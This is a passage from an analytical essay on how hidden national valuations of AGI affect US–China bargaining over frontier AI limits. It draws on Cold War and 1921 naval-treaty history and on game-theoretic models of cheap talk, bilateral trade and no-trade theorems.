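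Gorbachev may not have given his real reasons either. Yonas suspects that he feared the Soviet arms industry more than the American one, because an American test in space would have helped the Soviet industry argue for a ruinously expensive programme of its own. Yonas admits that this is partly guesswork. Baklanov claimed that Gorbachev used the myth of SDI as a pretext for surrender, but Baklanov took part in the 1991 coup against Gorbachev, which makes him a poor witness. If they were right, Gorbachev too was misstating what a limit on SDI was worth to him and why.

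Two days after the summit, the Soviet leadership ordered faster work on countermeasures. The plans included missiles that finished their vulnerable launch phase sooner and weapons to attack American satellites. Podvig finds that most of these projects used proven technology and cost relatively little. They gave Soviet leaders enough confidence to cut offensive weapons without first limiting SDI, and during 1987 they effectively dropped their objections to it. That December the two countries signed a treaty eliminating their intermediate-range missiles, an outcome close to the "zero option" that Reagan had proposed in 1981. By then SDI had lost most of its bargaining value, because the Soviet Union had found a cheaper way to protect itself.

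Historians still argue about whether SDI helped end the Cold War. Lazzari (2008), in *The Strategic Defense Initiative and the End of the Cold War*, considers it a useful but secondary influence, and thinks that Gorbachev would probably have sought an end to the conflict without it. Podvig thinks that it mostly made arms control harder. The Reykjavik talks support Podvig, since SDI was the issue the two sides could not settle. But SDI may also have encouraged the Soviets to make their large offer, and the records of the meeting cannot show what they would have offered without it.

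### The claim that a 1984 test was rigged

In 1993 the New York Times, citing four unnamed former Reagan administration officials, reported that American officials had rigged a missile defence test to deceive Moscow. According to the Los Angeles Times' summary, *Congress, Soviets Fooled on 'Star Wars,' Paper Says*, the four claimed that the deception also misled Congress and helped persuade the Soviet Union to spend tens of billions of dollars on a response. Caspar Weinberger, the former defence secretary who had supposedly approved the scheme, would neither confirm nor deny it.

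The test was part of the Army's Homing Overlay Experiment, which aimed to destroy an incoming warhead by flying an interceptor straight into it. Earlier interceptors had carried nuclear warheads because they could not steer precisely enough to hit a missile. The Army made four attempts over the Pacific in 1983 and 1984, and the fourth was the first successful interception of this kind, according to *The Homing Overlay Experiment* (2007), in the Army publication The Eagle.

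Congress asked its auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), to investigate. GAO's report, *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1994), confirmed that there had been a deception plan. The Defense Department wanted near misses to look like hits to influence Soviet views of American missile defences, and it put the necessary equipment on the target. The plan covered the first two tests but did not affect the result of either. Officials dropped the plan before the third test and never told Congress about it.

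In the fourth test, by contrast, GAO found that the interceptor did hit the target and destroyed it without the help of an explosive charge. Some deception equipment was still on board, but it did not interfere. The interceptor steered by its infrared sensor and did not follow a hidden beacon. However, the Defense Department had made the target easier for the sensor to see and did not report this to Congress. GAO considered the change reasonable because engineers were unsure how well the sensor would work. Even so, hitting an unusually visible target is weaker evidence that a missile shield would work than hitting a realistic one.

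The documents therefore confirm an intention to deceive Moscow, but contradict the claim that a fake collision in 1984 deceived it. The first flight took place in February 1983, a month before Reagan announced his initiative, so the deception cannot have begun as a plan to promote SDI. McFarlane, Reagan's national security adviser, later called SDI "the greatest sting operation in history". Yonas replied that there had been no sting and no plan. His denial is too broad if it covers the Army tests, but GAO's findings do not support McFarlane's broader claim either.

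The questions GAO listed for its inquiry did not include whether American deception changed Soviet spending. Podvig's documents give some reason to doubt that it did. In July 1985 the Soviet government approved a large programme of missile defence and space weapons, but many of the projects were older than SDI, so the programme may not have been purely the expensive reaction that the anonymous officials described. One project, an orbiting laser called Skif, had started in 1976. Podvig thinks the arms industry bundled such projects into an answer to SDI partly to get more reliable access to money.

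American boasting may still have helped the Soviet industry make its case. Yonas suggests that false technical information the CIA fed to the Soviets in another operation might explain some of the alarming advice Gorbachev received. Nobody has shown that a particular American deception caused a particular Soviet decision. Americans paid most visibly for SDI. GAO put its cost at over $30 billion by 1993, the year the government declared the "Star Wars era" over.

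### The Washington Naval Conference

Stalin's and Reagan's rivals had to guess what each leader would really accept. In 1921 American negotiators could read it in a telegram.

The United States, Britain and Japan were then in a costly race to build battleships. When the Washington Naval Conference opened on 12 November, the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed scrapping many ships and limiting the main battle fleets to a ratio of 10:10:6, with Japan receiving the 6. The Japanese delegation said Japan needed 7. Japanese naval planners believed that an attacking fleet had to be about 50 percent larger than the defender's, and with 7 Japan could deny the Americans that margin.

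Under the treaty that followed, the United States and Britain could each keep 525,000 tons of these ships. A Japanese share of 6 came to 315,000 tons, and a share of 7 would have come to 367,500. The difference of 52,500 tons equaled one and a half battleships of the largest size the treaty allowed.

The Black Chamber, an American bureau in New York, had broken the diplomatic codes Japan was using. Its head, Herbert Yardley, later published some of the messages in *The American Black Chamber* (1931). On 28 November Tokyo cabled its delegates to avoid a clash with the United States. They should keep working for 7 but could fall back to 6.5 if necessary. If that failed, they could accept 6, provided that the powers agreed to reduce their Pacific defences or at least leave them as they were.

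Hughes thus learned the lowest ratio Japan would accept and what it wanted in exchange, while its delegates were still demanding a higher ratio. He insisted on 6, and on 10 December Tokyo told its delegation to accept. The Americans and the British agreed not to build new fortifications on many of their Pacific possessions, including the Philippines and Guam. This was not a big concession for Hughes, because Congress had shown little interest in paying for them. Japan also kept the *Mutsu*, a nearly new battleship that Hughes had wanted to scrap.

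Some invented numbers show why the telegram mattered. Suppose Hughes valued a deal at 6 at 10 points, a deal at 6.5 at 7 points, and a failed conference at zero. Suppose he knew Japan would accept 6.5 but not whether it would accept 6. Holding out for 6 would make sense only if he thought the chance of Japanese agreement was above 70%, since 70% of 10 is 7. Without the telegram, he might reasonably have put that chance at 60% and settled for 6.5, but having read it, he could hold out with little risk.

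The same intelligence could have helped Japan if the lowest ratio it would accept had been higher. If Japan had cabled its delegates to go home unless they got 6.5, Hughes would have had good reason to concede it, and the conference, which might otherwise have collapsed, would have produced a treaty. Reading a rival's instructions makes an agreement more likely, but when the rival is bluffing, the state that reads them also gets most of the gain.

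The codebreakers may not have changed the result. Yardley had lost his job when the government closed the Black Chamber in 1929, and he needed a book that would sell. Hughes had other reasons to stand firm, since he based his ratio on the fleets the three countries already had or were building. The head of the Japanese delegation, the navy minister Kato Tomosaburo, believed that Japan could not afford to race against American industry, and he might have accepted 6 even if Hughes had known less. The intercepts probably gave Hughes the confidence to wait, but any estimate of how far he would have moved without them is a guess.

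Kato Kanji, the delegation's chief naval expert, was sincere when he demanded 7. He thought that anything less would endanger Japan, and he bitterly opposed the settlement. But his claim misrepresented the position of his government, which was ready to overrule him. The Americans could tell his view from the government's because they had read the government's instructions.

### How far the comparison with AGI holds

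Battleships could be measured by weight, and governments in 1921 broadly agreed on what they were for. Japan could therefore state its position in a telegram as 7, then 6.5, then 6. A government whose departments disagree about AGI, however, may never have decided what it would accept in exchange for stopping development, so spies who stole all the relevant papers might still not find a reservation price.

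The atomic bomb's effects were also public knowledge by the time Stalin belittled it, so anyone could compare his words with the destruction of Hiroshima. The Soviet test of 1949 then showed that he had wanted a bomb, and American aircraft detected the fallout within days. There is no agreed test that would reveal AGI in the same way. A leader who calls AGI a fantasy contradicts forecasts, and his own scientists may disagree about which forecasts to believe.

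SDI is the closest precedent. The technology was unproven, its supporters and critics disagreed by a decade or more about when it would work, and its value depended on how the other side responded. GAO could still establish, years later, whether a particular interceptor had hit its target. Evaluators can likewise check whether an AI model solves a particular set of problems, but neither they nor the model's developers can tell from the result how much its successors will add to a country's economy or army.

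Because AI has many uses, deception about AGI is easier to attempt and harder to prove. Stalin feigned indifference to the atomic bomb, but historians later read his orders for a crash programme, which are difficult to reconcile with indifference. A government might pay for large data centres because it expects AGI, or because it wants better translation software and more productive factories. If it told a rival that it was interested only in the factories, even its own archives might not show whether it was lying.

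The historical record is also likely to be biased toward deceptions that were later exposed. These three came to light through Yardley's memoir, the GAO inquiry and the opening of Soviet files. A deception that left no papers and angered no insiders would be missing from the record, so these cases cannot show how often states misstate what a weapon is worth to them, or how often they get away with it.

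## What unverifiable statements about AGI can convey

Much of what governments say about AGI is what economists call cheap talk, meaning statements that a speaker can make without giving anything up, that bind no one and that nobody can check. Historians can compare what Stalin said about the atomic bomb with the orders he gave, but a negotiator discussing limits on frontier AI usually has to judge a rival's statements without seeing any orders.

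In Fearon's model of crisis bargaining, unverifiable statements convey nothing, because every kind of state would say whatever got it better terms. That result depends on the speaker wanting the listener to believe the same thing whatever the truth is, which is not always the case.

### When a speaker has reason to be honest

*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives the example of Sally, a job applicant who knows her own ability and can say anything about it without penalty. An employer has a demanding job and an undemanding one, and wants to give her whichever suits her. If Sally would also be happier in the job that suits her, a successful lie would put her in the wrong job, so she will tell the truth and the employer can believe her. But if the demanding job pays so well that she wants it regardless, she will claim to be able whether or not she is, and the employer will learn nothing.

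A state that is only haggling over the price of its restraint is like the Sally who always wants the better-paid job. But misleading a rival can also hurt the state that does it. In the earlier example, State A would pay at most 60 for State B to accept limits. If B needs 40, it might like A to think it needs 50, but if A thought B needed 70, A would have no reason to keep negotiating. B's interests therefore partly match A's, which leaves some room for honest talk.

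### The Crawford–Sobel model

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows how much a speaker can convey when he wants to exaggerate by only a limited amount. In the model, a sender who knows the truth sends a message to a receiver who does not, and the receiver then acts.

Suppose B's valuation of AGI lies somewhere on a scale from 0 to 1, and A considers every point equally likely. A wants its response to match B's true valuation, while B wants the response to be higher by a gap *b*, which both sides know. Each loses the square of the distance between the response and the one it wanted:

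A's loss = (response − truth)²

B's loss = (response − truth − *b*)²

Let *b* be 0.1. B cannot convey an exact figure, because if A believed whatever it heard, B would claim 0.5 when its true figure was 0.4. If A learned to subtract 0.1, B would claim 0.6. But if A recognises only two messages, "we care a little" and "we care a lot", B can exaggerate only by switching from the first to the second, which may overstate its figure by more than B wants.

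The two messages divide at some point *t*. A's best response to "a little" is the middle of the lower range, *t*/2, and its best response to "a lot" is the middle of the upper range, (*t* + 1)/2. If B is exactly at *t*, it must be indifferent between these two responses, so its ideal response, *t* + 0.1, must lie halfway between them. This gives *t* = 0.3, and A's responses are 0.15 and 0.65. If B is at 0.2, its ideal response is 0.3, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it truthfully says "a little".

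The same condition applies at each dividing point when there are more messages. As Wolitzky (2024) shows in *Lecture 4*, from a course at MIT, it simplifies to:

next point = 2 × this point − previous point + 4*b*

Each range is therefore 4*b* longer than the one below it. With *N* distinct messages, these extra lengths add up to 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b*, which must be below 1 to leave room for the lowest range. *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (2026) derives the same limits: the gap *b* must be below 1/4 for two messages, 1/12 for three, and 1/24 for four.

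| Gap *b* | Most messages that can survive | Where they divide |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.02, 0.09, 0.19, 0.33, 0.51, 0.74 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13, 0.47 |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.30 |
| 0.20 | 2 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | B conveys nothing |

A state with a gap of 0.1 can credibly say that it cares about AGI a lot or a little, but nothing more exact. Even this crude message reduces A's average squared error from 0.083 to 0.031. B gains by the same amount, because B also loses when A guesses badly.

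A learns more from "a little", which places B in the bottom 30% of the scale, than from "a lot", which leaves everything from 0.3 to 1. In general, a statement is more informative when it goes against the speaker's interest. If B wanted to seem less interested in AGI than it was, because it feared export controls, the dividing point would move to 0.7 and "a lot" would become the more informative message.

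The model is hard to apply to AGI because A has to know which way B wants to mislead it, and B may have motives to do so in either direction. The model also assumes that both sides know the size of the gap. Nobody has measured the gap for the United States or China, so we cannot use the figures in the table to work out how many messages either country could send.

There is also always an outcome in which A ignores everything B says and B, knowing this, has no reason to choose its words carefully. Farrell and Rabin consider this absurd when the two sides' interests match, because people normally first take words in their usual sense, then ask why the speaker would want them to believe the statement. This outcome is less absurd between two governments that have long treated each other's statements as propaganda. In *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected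 errors in the original proof but confirmed the theorem.

### Why no penalty makes both kinds of state honest

A state that fears export controls has a reason not to boast about AGI, but no size of penalty would keep it honest. The earlier example, in which A imposes controls that reduce B's payoff by *d* whenever A thinks B is convinced, shows why.

A sceptical B has a reason to lie unless the penalty *d* is at least 30, and a convinced B has a reason to lie unless *d* is zero, so no value of *d* makes both kinds of B honest.

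The same problem arises with other numbers, because the controls reduce B's payoff by the same amount whether B is convinced or only pretending to be. Raising *d* therefore makes honesty more attractive to a sceptical B and, by the same amount, less attractive to a convinced one.

Both kinds of B can be honest once A gives B three-quarters of the gains, though an equal split is not enough. A would then offer 50 to a B that said it was sceptical and 57.5 to one that said it was convinced, with a penalty of 7.5. But A would not need to ask which kind B is, because both would accept 50.

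The result also depends on B being able to refuse a low offer safely. If A imposed the controls after a refusal too, and the penalty were exactly 30, neither kind of B would gain by lying. A could then believe B's statements because A was also observing B's actions.

### Talk before bargaining

*Cheap Talk in Bilateral Trade* (Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser, 2026) proves that talk cannot help either side in a negotiation where one side names a price, the other can only accept or reject it, and only one thing is for sale. In the paper's model, a seller and a buyer can talk for as many rounds as they like before the seller sets the price. In one example, an agreed code for the buyer's valuation would, if used honestly, raise the seller's expected profit from $11.90 to $15.60 and the buyer's expected gain from $2.50 to $2.70. But a buyer who values the item at $50 could gain $24 on average by using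 the wrong code word, so the seller ignores the code and both lose the benefit.

Unverifiable statements can convey more when both sides influence the price. Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap talk can matter in bargaining*, consider a buyer and a seller who first say whether they are keen to trade and then each submit a sealed price. Sounding keen leads to worse terms, but if neither side sounds keen, the negotiation may collapse. Only someone with a lot to gain from a deal will accept worse terms to keep the negotiation going, so a claim to be keen is informative.

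In the AGI example, a deal produces a joint gain of 40 if B is sceptical and 10 if B is convinced. A sceptical B therefore has more to lose if the talks collapse, and more reason to admit that it wants a deal. B's willingness to admit this gives A a rough idea of B's valuation, but not enough information to work out the lowest price B would accept.

States can also talk usefully about which limits they prefer. Tucker-Foltz and Zeckhauser illustrate this with a dealer who has one car, either red or blue. Half of the buyers are thrifty and will take only their favourite colour, while the others will pay more and hardly mind which colour they get. If buyers name their favourite colour before they learn which car is for sale, the dealer charges less when the colour matches, to keep the thrifty buyers. This raises the dealer's expected profit from $8 to $9 and the average buyer's gain from $0.50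 to $2.

Similarly, B might mind a cap on the size of training runs less than a ban on AI systems that do AI research. If the two restrictions were about equally useful to A, B would have little reason to lie about which it preferred, even if it exaggerated how much it minded each one. Wolitzky describes a related result in which a seller who only wants to make a sale can credibly tell a buyer which of two goods is better. He doubts, however, that the seller would still be honest if its goals were slightly different.

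A has secrets too, which most of these models leave out. *Pre-play Communication in Games of Two-Sided Incomplete Information* (Fey, Kim and Rothenberg, 2007) models two players with secrets who talk and then decide how much effort to make. If their effort has no limits, they can usually reveal everything. Realistic limits make honesty harder, especially when one player's effort replaces the other's, as when allies share the cost of defence. Honesty is easier in an arms race, where each side does more when the other does, although limited resources make it harder there too. A race to AGI looks more like an arms race than shared defence, which is mildly encouraging, but China's limited access to advanced chips is the sort of constraint that makes talk less informative.

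### When several audiences hear the same statement

When a head of government talks about AGI, voters, investors and the country's own laboratories are usually listening along with the rival state. Farrell and Gibbons (1989) show in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* that an extra audience can make a statement either more or less believable. They predict whether a speaker will be honest in public by adding up what he would gain or lose with each audience by telling the truth. Listeners can believe the statement if no speaker, whatever he privately knows, would gain overall by lying.

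Suppose A's controls would impose a loss of 40 on B. A sceptical B gains 10 by being honest with A, because claiming to be convinced would bring it a payment of 30 but a loss of 40 from the controls. A convinced B loses 40 by being honest. Suppose also that investors will put money into B's laboratories if they think its government is convinced, and that this money is worth 45 to a convinced government, which expects much more from it, but only 5 to a sceptical one.

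| | Gain from honesty with A | Gain from honesty with investors | Gain from honesty in public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical B | 10 | −5 | 5 |
| Convinced B | −40 | 45 | 5 |

In private, a convinced B would lie to A, and a sceptical B would lie to the investors. In public, both kinds of B would tell the truth, because a lie would lose B more with one audience than it gained with the other. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline.

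Public statements are credible here only because the investment is worth much more to a convinced government. If the investment were worth 25 to both kinds of government, each would gain 15 by lying in public. No single value would work for both, because it would have to be at most 10 to keep a sceptical B honest and at least 40 to keep a convinced B honest. An audience that rewards enthusiasm about AGI therefore makes a government's statements credible only if the reward matters more to a government that is actually convinced.

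The speech also has audiences other than investors. Voters who worry about their jobs may want to hear that AGI is far off, while researchers deciding where to work may want to hear that their government believes in it. A foreign analyst could not interpret the speech without knowing how much the government cared about each group.

Extra listeners can also prevent leaders from being as honest as they would be in private. Farrell and Gibbons suggest that if every statement at a summit were public, leaders might only posture. A president who doubted that AGI was near might admit this to a rival over dinner, but not on television if his country's stock market depended on AI companies. *Linguistic Indirectness in Public Cheap-Talk Games* (2025) finds a similar effect in a version of the Crawford–Sobel model, where witnesses can widen the effective gap between the speaker's and listener's interests.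 In one case, the gap grows from 0.08 to 0.0864, enough to reduce the number of credible messages from three to two.

Farrell and Gibbons also prove that a speaker who would be honest with each audience privately will be honest with both in public, but they assume only two possible truths. McLean (2008), in *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, a master's thesis, found that with three kinds of speaker, private talk can be informative when public talk is not. Valuations of AGI come in many degrees, so Farrell and Gibbons's theorem may not apply to them. Battaglini and Makarov's laboratory study, *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, found that adding a second listener changed communication between the speaker and the first.

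A leader may prefer to say nothing. Farrell and Gibbons describe a boss who knows which of two employees will get a promotion but keeps quiet because the other would leave. A government might likewise keep quiet about whether it expects AGI, hoping that its laboratories will keep investing in case it does and that its rival will hold off on controls in case it does not.

### Reputation and private diplomacy

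Most of these models assume that the two sides deal with each other only once. The political scientist Anne Sartori argues in *Deterrence by Diplomacy* (2005) that states are often honest because they will need others to believe them later. A state caught bluffing cannot use diplomacy effectively for a while. States admit when an issue matters little to them so that others will believe them when an issue matters a lot. Sartori thinks China's warnings before it entered the Korean War failed partly because Beijing had earlier threatened to take Taiwan and had not done so.

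Honesty of this kind may benefit one side more than the other. *Renegotiation-Proof Cheap Talk* (2025) studies a repeated version of the Crawford–Sobel model in which the listener rewards honesty by moving its decision partway toward what the speaker wants. The listener still benefits more than the speaker.

Reputation is a weaker restraint when lies take a long time to come out. Suppose a sceptical B would gain 30 by pretending to be convinced, and discounts the future at 5% a year. If the lie were certain to come out after a year, a reputation worth about 32 would be enough to deter B. If there were only an even chance of exposure, after ten years, B's reputation would have to be worth about 98. The leaders who told the lie might also have left office by then.

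Even the arrival of AGI might not expose a lie, since a government can call a wrong forecast an honest mistake. Rivals can check narrower claims much sooner, such as whether a government built the data centre it announced. A record of accurate narrow claims might make a state's larger claims more believable, but a state planning a large lie would also want that record.

Some people are honest even when lying would benefit them. Farrell and Rabin cite an experiment in which bargainers who could talk did better than is theoretically possible for people who lie whenever it suits them. This gives diplomats some reason to trust what they are told, although diplomats speak under instructions and the subjects of the experiment did not.

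Robert Trager's *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (2010) offers a reason to take private statements seriously that does not depend on honesty or reputation. A state that receives a threat may respond by arming, looking for allies or becoming more hostile. A government that cares little about an issue will not want to provoke this, so a private threat suggests that the government making it cares a good deal. Kristopher Ramsay's *Cheap Talk Diplomacy, Voluntary Negotiations, and Variable Bargaining Power* (2011) also finds a role for private talk in negotiations that either side can decline to enter.

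With AGI, a statement could be risky because it might provoke export controls. If B would lose 40 from the controls, a sceptical B would not claim to be convinced just to get an extra 30, so A could believe a B that made the claim. But a convinced B would make it only if it gained something it valued at more than 40. That could happen if A was about to insist on a complete halt to frontier development and would drop the demand once it understood how strongly B felt. A private warning that B will never accept a complete halt could therefore be informative. A private assurance that B expects little from AGI is harder to believe, because it provokes no hostile response and a convinced B could give it as safely as a sceptical one.

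## How hidden valuations shrink or close the bargaining window

State A has to decide how much to offer State B for accepting frontier limits, even if it cannot rely on what B says about AGI. If A would offer up to 60, and B would want at least 20 if it is sceptical about AGI and at least 50 if it is convinced, a deal is possible either way. But A's uncertainty about which kind of B it faces can still prevent an agreement.

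### Gambling on a low offer

Suppose A makes a single offer, which B can only accept or refuse, and A thinks the two kinds of B are equally likely. If A offers 50, both kinds accept and A is sure to gain 10. If A offers 20, or slightly more, only a sceptical B accepts, so A gains 40 half the time, an average of 20. An offer in between would give a sceptical B more than necessary without getting a convinced B to accept.

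| | A offers 20 | A offers 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a deal | 50% | 100% |
| A's average gain | 20 | 10 |
| B's average gain | 0 | 15 |
| Joint gain | 20 | 25 |

A therefore offers 20, and half of the possible deals fail, although a price of 55 would have left both states better off in every one of them. This can happen without anyone lying, because A takes a reasonable gamble in its own interest and a convinced B refuses terms that would leave it worse off.

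A does better with the low offer whenever the chance that B is sceptical exceeds one quarter, because 40 times that chance is then more than 10. An American negotiator who accepted CNAS's view that AGI does not guide the Chinese AI community might easily put the chance above one quarter. The states in Fearon's model run a similar risk when they demand more than some opponents will concede.

The more A values the deal, the more confident it must be that B is sceptical before a low offer is worthwhile. If A would pay at most 52, a one-in-sixteen chance that B is sceptical is enough. If it would pay 80, it needs a one-in-two chance, and if it would pay 200, it needs a five-in-six chance. Low offers are therefore most likely to ruin a deal with a convinced B when A would have gained little from it.

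If B refuses, A could make a better offer a year later. But a sceptical B who expects 50 next year will not take 20 today. Suppose both states discount the future at 5% a year. Waiting for 50 would give a sceptical B a gain of 30 next year, which is worth 28.5 now, so A would have to offer 48.5 to get an immediate agreement. A would then gain 11.5 at once if B is sceptical, or 10 a year later if B is convinced, which averages 10.5 in today's terms. That is hardly better than offering 50 at the start. To gain 20 on average, A has to persuade B that its offer is final, and then keep its word after a refusal even though a second offer would benefit A. If A does make a second offer, both states will have spent another year developing the systems that A wanted to limit.

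### When neither side knows the other's limit

So far we have assumed that B knows the most A would pay. In practice, neither state knows the other's limit, and each can gain by misstating its own.

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that this problem has no complete solution. No bargaining procedure can produce a deal in every case where one would benefit both sides, and only in those cases, under the following conditions:

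- A buyer and a seller bargain over one thing that they cannot divide.
- Each knows its own valuation but not the other's, and neither valuation gives any clue to the other.
- Each side's valuation could lie anywhere within some range, and the two ranges overlap.
- Both sides care only about their average gain, and money is worth the same to them with or without a deal.
- Either side can walk away, and no outsider contributes money.

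The theorem covers sealed bids, haggling, mediation and any other bargaining procedure, including those not yet invented. To prove this, Myerson and Satterthwaite imagine a mediator who asks both sides for their valuations, then acts for each side as it would have acted under some other procedure. If a side could gain by lying to this mediator, it could also have done better in the original procedure by acting differently. They therefore need to show only that no mediator can get honest answers and also arrange every worthwhile deal.

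A seller with a low cost can claim a higher one, so the mediator must give it at least as much for telling the truth as it could get by exaggerating. The buyer needs a similar reward for admitting how much it would pay. Suppose both valuations could fall anywhere between 0 and 100, with every figure equally likely. To keep both sides honest and still arrange every worthwhile deal, the mediator would have to give each side, on average, the whole joint gain. That gain averages 16.7, so the two rewards would total 33.3, and an outsider would have to supply the 16.7 that the deal doesn't cover.

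It is hard to think of anyone who would pay the United States and China to agree. A broker seeking to profit from the deal would make agreement less likely. In the same example, Myerson and Satterthwaite show that a broker who maximised its own profit would allow a deal only when the buyer's valuation exceeded the seller's by at least 50, which happens one time in eight.

The economists Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson had already studied a simple procedure for this case. Both sides name a price at the same moment. If the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint, and otherwise there is no deal. Neither side names its true limit. In the equilibrium that Chatterjee and Samuelson found, the two prices are:

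seller's price = ⅔ × its cost + 25

buyer's price = ⅔ × its valuation + 8.3

If State A is the buyer and would pay 60, it names 48.3. The result then depends on B:

| B's cost | B's price | A's price | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 38.3 | 48.3 | Deal at 43.3 |
| 35 | 48.3 | 48.3 | Deal at 48.3 |
| 50 | 58.3 | 48.3 | No deal, although both could have gained |

In general, the two sides agree only when the buyer's valuation exceeds the seller's by at least 25, a quarter of the scale. They reach a deal in 9 of 32 cases, although a deal would benefit both in 16. The missed deals offer the least to gain, so the pair still keeps 84% of the possible joint gain. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no other procedure would do better on average in this example.

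The 16% loss may be more serious than it sounds because it counts only the two bargainers' gains. If frontier limits would also make other countries safer, a deal that barely benefits Washington and Beijing could still greatly benefit everyone else.

#### When a fixed price works

The problem disappears if everyone knows that a window exists and roughly where it is. Suppose both states know that B's cost is between 20 and 50 and A's limit is between 55 and 80. A price of 52 would suit both, whatever their exact figures. Neither would gain by misstating its valuation, because the price would not depend on what it said. The theorem does not apply here because the two ranges do not overlap.

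A fixed price can also work when valuations take only a few values. In Myerson and Satterthwaite's example, the seller's cost is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's valuation is either 0 or 3. A price of 2 produces a deal only in the one combination where both can gain. The earlier example, in which B has two possible valuations, is similar because any price from 50 to 60 would suit A and both kinds of B. The low offer therefore fails because A prefers to gamble even though a suitable price exists, which is a different reason from the one in the theorem.

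This remedy is fragile, because no single price would work if A's limit could be either 40 or 60. A deal between the less eager A and a sceptical B needs a price of 40 or less, while a deal between the more eager A and a convinced B needs a price of at least 50.

Even an imperfect fixed price can preserve much of the gain. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) found that the loss is at most half the possible gain when the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median valuation. If each side's valuation were equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 100, independently of the other's, a fixed price of 50 would produce a deal only a quarter of the time but keep 75% of the possible gain. Somebody would still have to choose the price, and until then each state would have good reason to misstate its valuation.

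#### How well the theorem fits frontier limits

Some of the theorem's conditions fit frontier limits poorly. Washington and Beijing could divide what they were bargaining over, so if they failed to agree on a strict cap on training, they might still agree on a looser one. They would compensate each other with tariff concessions, minerals and chips as well as money. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, drop the assumption that money is worth the same to each side with or without a deal. They show that the two sides can then sometimes make every worthwhile trade, for example when private information does not change their preferences too much. Private beliefs about AGI might change a state's preferences enormously, so this result may not help much here.

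The condition that fits this case worst is that the two valuations are independent. A's fear of a rival's AGI and B's reluctance to give up its own both depend on whether AGI is coming. If B found out how much A was willing to pay, it would learn something about A's forecast and might decide that B's forecast had been too low.

### When an offer changes what the other side believes

A government sceptical about AGI might wonder what another government knew if it received a very generous offer from them to stop frontier development. In the same way, a landowner who was sure there was no oil under his field might think again if his neighbour offered him a fortune for the drilling rights, because the neighbour might have seen a survey.

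B's cost is its probability of AGI times 200. It starts at 10%, which gives a cost of 20. Suppose that each extra 10 that A offers raises B's probability by some fixed amount. The lowest offer that B would accept then depends on how strongly it reacts:

| Rise in B's probability for each 10 offered | Lowest offer B would accept |
|---|---|
| None | 20 |
| 1 percentage point | 25 |
| 2 points | 33.3 |
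| 3 points | 50 |
| 4 points | 100 |
| 5 points or more | No offer is enough |

With a rise of 2 points, an offer of 33.3 raises B's probability to 16.7% and its cost also to 33.3. With a rise of 3 points, B needs as much as a convinced state would have wanted from the start. Above about 3.3 points, the window closes, because an offer of 60, the most A would pay, would push B's probability past 30%. At 5 points or more, every increase in the offer raises B's cost by at least as much, so no offer from A can secure B's agreement.

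An eager buyer's high offer could thus put a sceptic off a deal, even if the buyer never mentions AGI. A modest offer might work better, but B is more likely to refuse it if B is already convinced about AGI.

#### Why a rival's agreement can be bad news

*Information, Trade and Common Knowledge* (Milgrom and Stokey, 1982) takes this reasoning to its conclusion. It begins with a grain trader who receives a private report on the crop halfway through the growing season and wonders whether to speculate on it. The report may be accurate, but anyone willing to take the other side of the bet may have a report too, and that willingness is a reason for the trader to doubt the first report.

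In their worked example, two people consider betting a dollar on some event. The first wins if it happens and the second wins if it does not. A signal from 1 to 5 gives some indication of the outcome:

| Signal | How often it occurs | First bettor's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 80% |
| 2 | 20% | 25% |
| 3 | 10% | 50% |
| 4 | 20% | 75% |
| 5 | 25% | 20% |

Each bettor sees the signal imperfectly. The first cannot tell 1 from 2, or 3 from 4, while the second cannot tell 2 from 3, or 4 from 5. Suppose the signal is 3. The first bettor knows only that it is 3 or 4, and calculates that she has a two-thirds chance of winning. The second knows only that it is 2 or 3, and calculates that he has a two-thirds chance. If neither reasons any further, both accept the bet.

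A more careful first bettor considers what she would do if she had seen "1 or 2". The second bettor can recognise a 1 and would refuse to bet on it because he would probably lose. If he accepted, the signal must be 2, where she has only a 25% chance of winning, so she should refuse. She should also refuse at 5. The second bettor can follow her reasoning. If he sees "4 or 5" and she accepts, the signal must be 4, which is bad for him, so he refuses. Both are willing to bet only when the signal is 3, where each has an even chance of winning. Neither can expect to gain, so anyone who dislikes risk even slightly will decline.

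Milgrom and Stokey prove that, in general, private information alone gives traders no reason to trade if they had already made every worthwhile trade before receiving it and agree about what any piece of evidence would mean. The result also assumes it is common knowledge that all of them want the trade, meaning that each knows it, each knows that the others know it, and so on.

#### Different information and different starting opinions

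*Learning and belief based trade* states the usual version of the no-trade result, which assumes that the traders have a common prior, meaning they would give the same probabilities if they had the same information. Their forecasts can then differ only because one of them knows something the other does not. When A offers to pay for limits, B learns that A has seen something alarming, and when B accepts, A learns that B has not. Their forecasts converge as they bargain, and the part of the window that came from their disagreement shrinks.

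If the two states have different priors, bargaining might not bring their forecasts together. If B knows that A has no evidence B lacks, a large offer shows only that A interprets the evidence differently, and B can accept it while still thinking A is wrong.

Milgrom and Stokey allow traders to start with different opinions about the outcome, as long as they agree on how to interpret new evidence. But they assume that the traders have already made all the bets their different opinions would justify. The United States and China have not made such bets about AGI, because there has never been a market in frontier limits. A gap that comes from different priors can therefore still make a deal possible.

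The difference between two national forecasts probably reflects both secret information and honest disagreement, and a government may find it hard to tell the two apart. The worst case for a deal is when Washington has seen results from a powerful unreleased model and Beijing suspects it. Publishing the results would narrow the gap directly, but it would also show Beijing that Washington had no further secret behind its offer.

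Governments may also reason less carefully than the theorem requires. Milgrom and Stokey show that two bettors still make the bet if each asks only whether the other would accept and doesn't work out what that acceptance implies. Officials who want a trade agreement for other reasons may not think hard about why the other side finds the agreement's AI terms attractive.

#### When a deal is more than a bet

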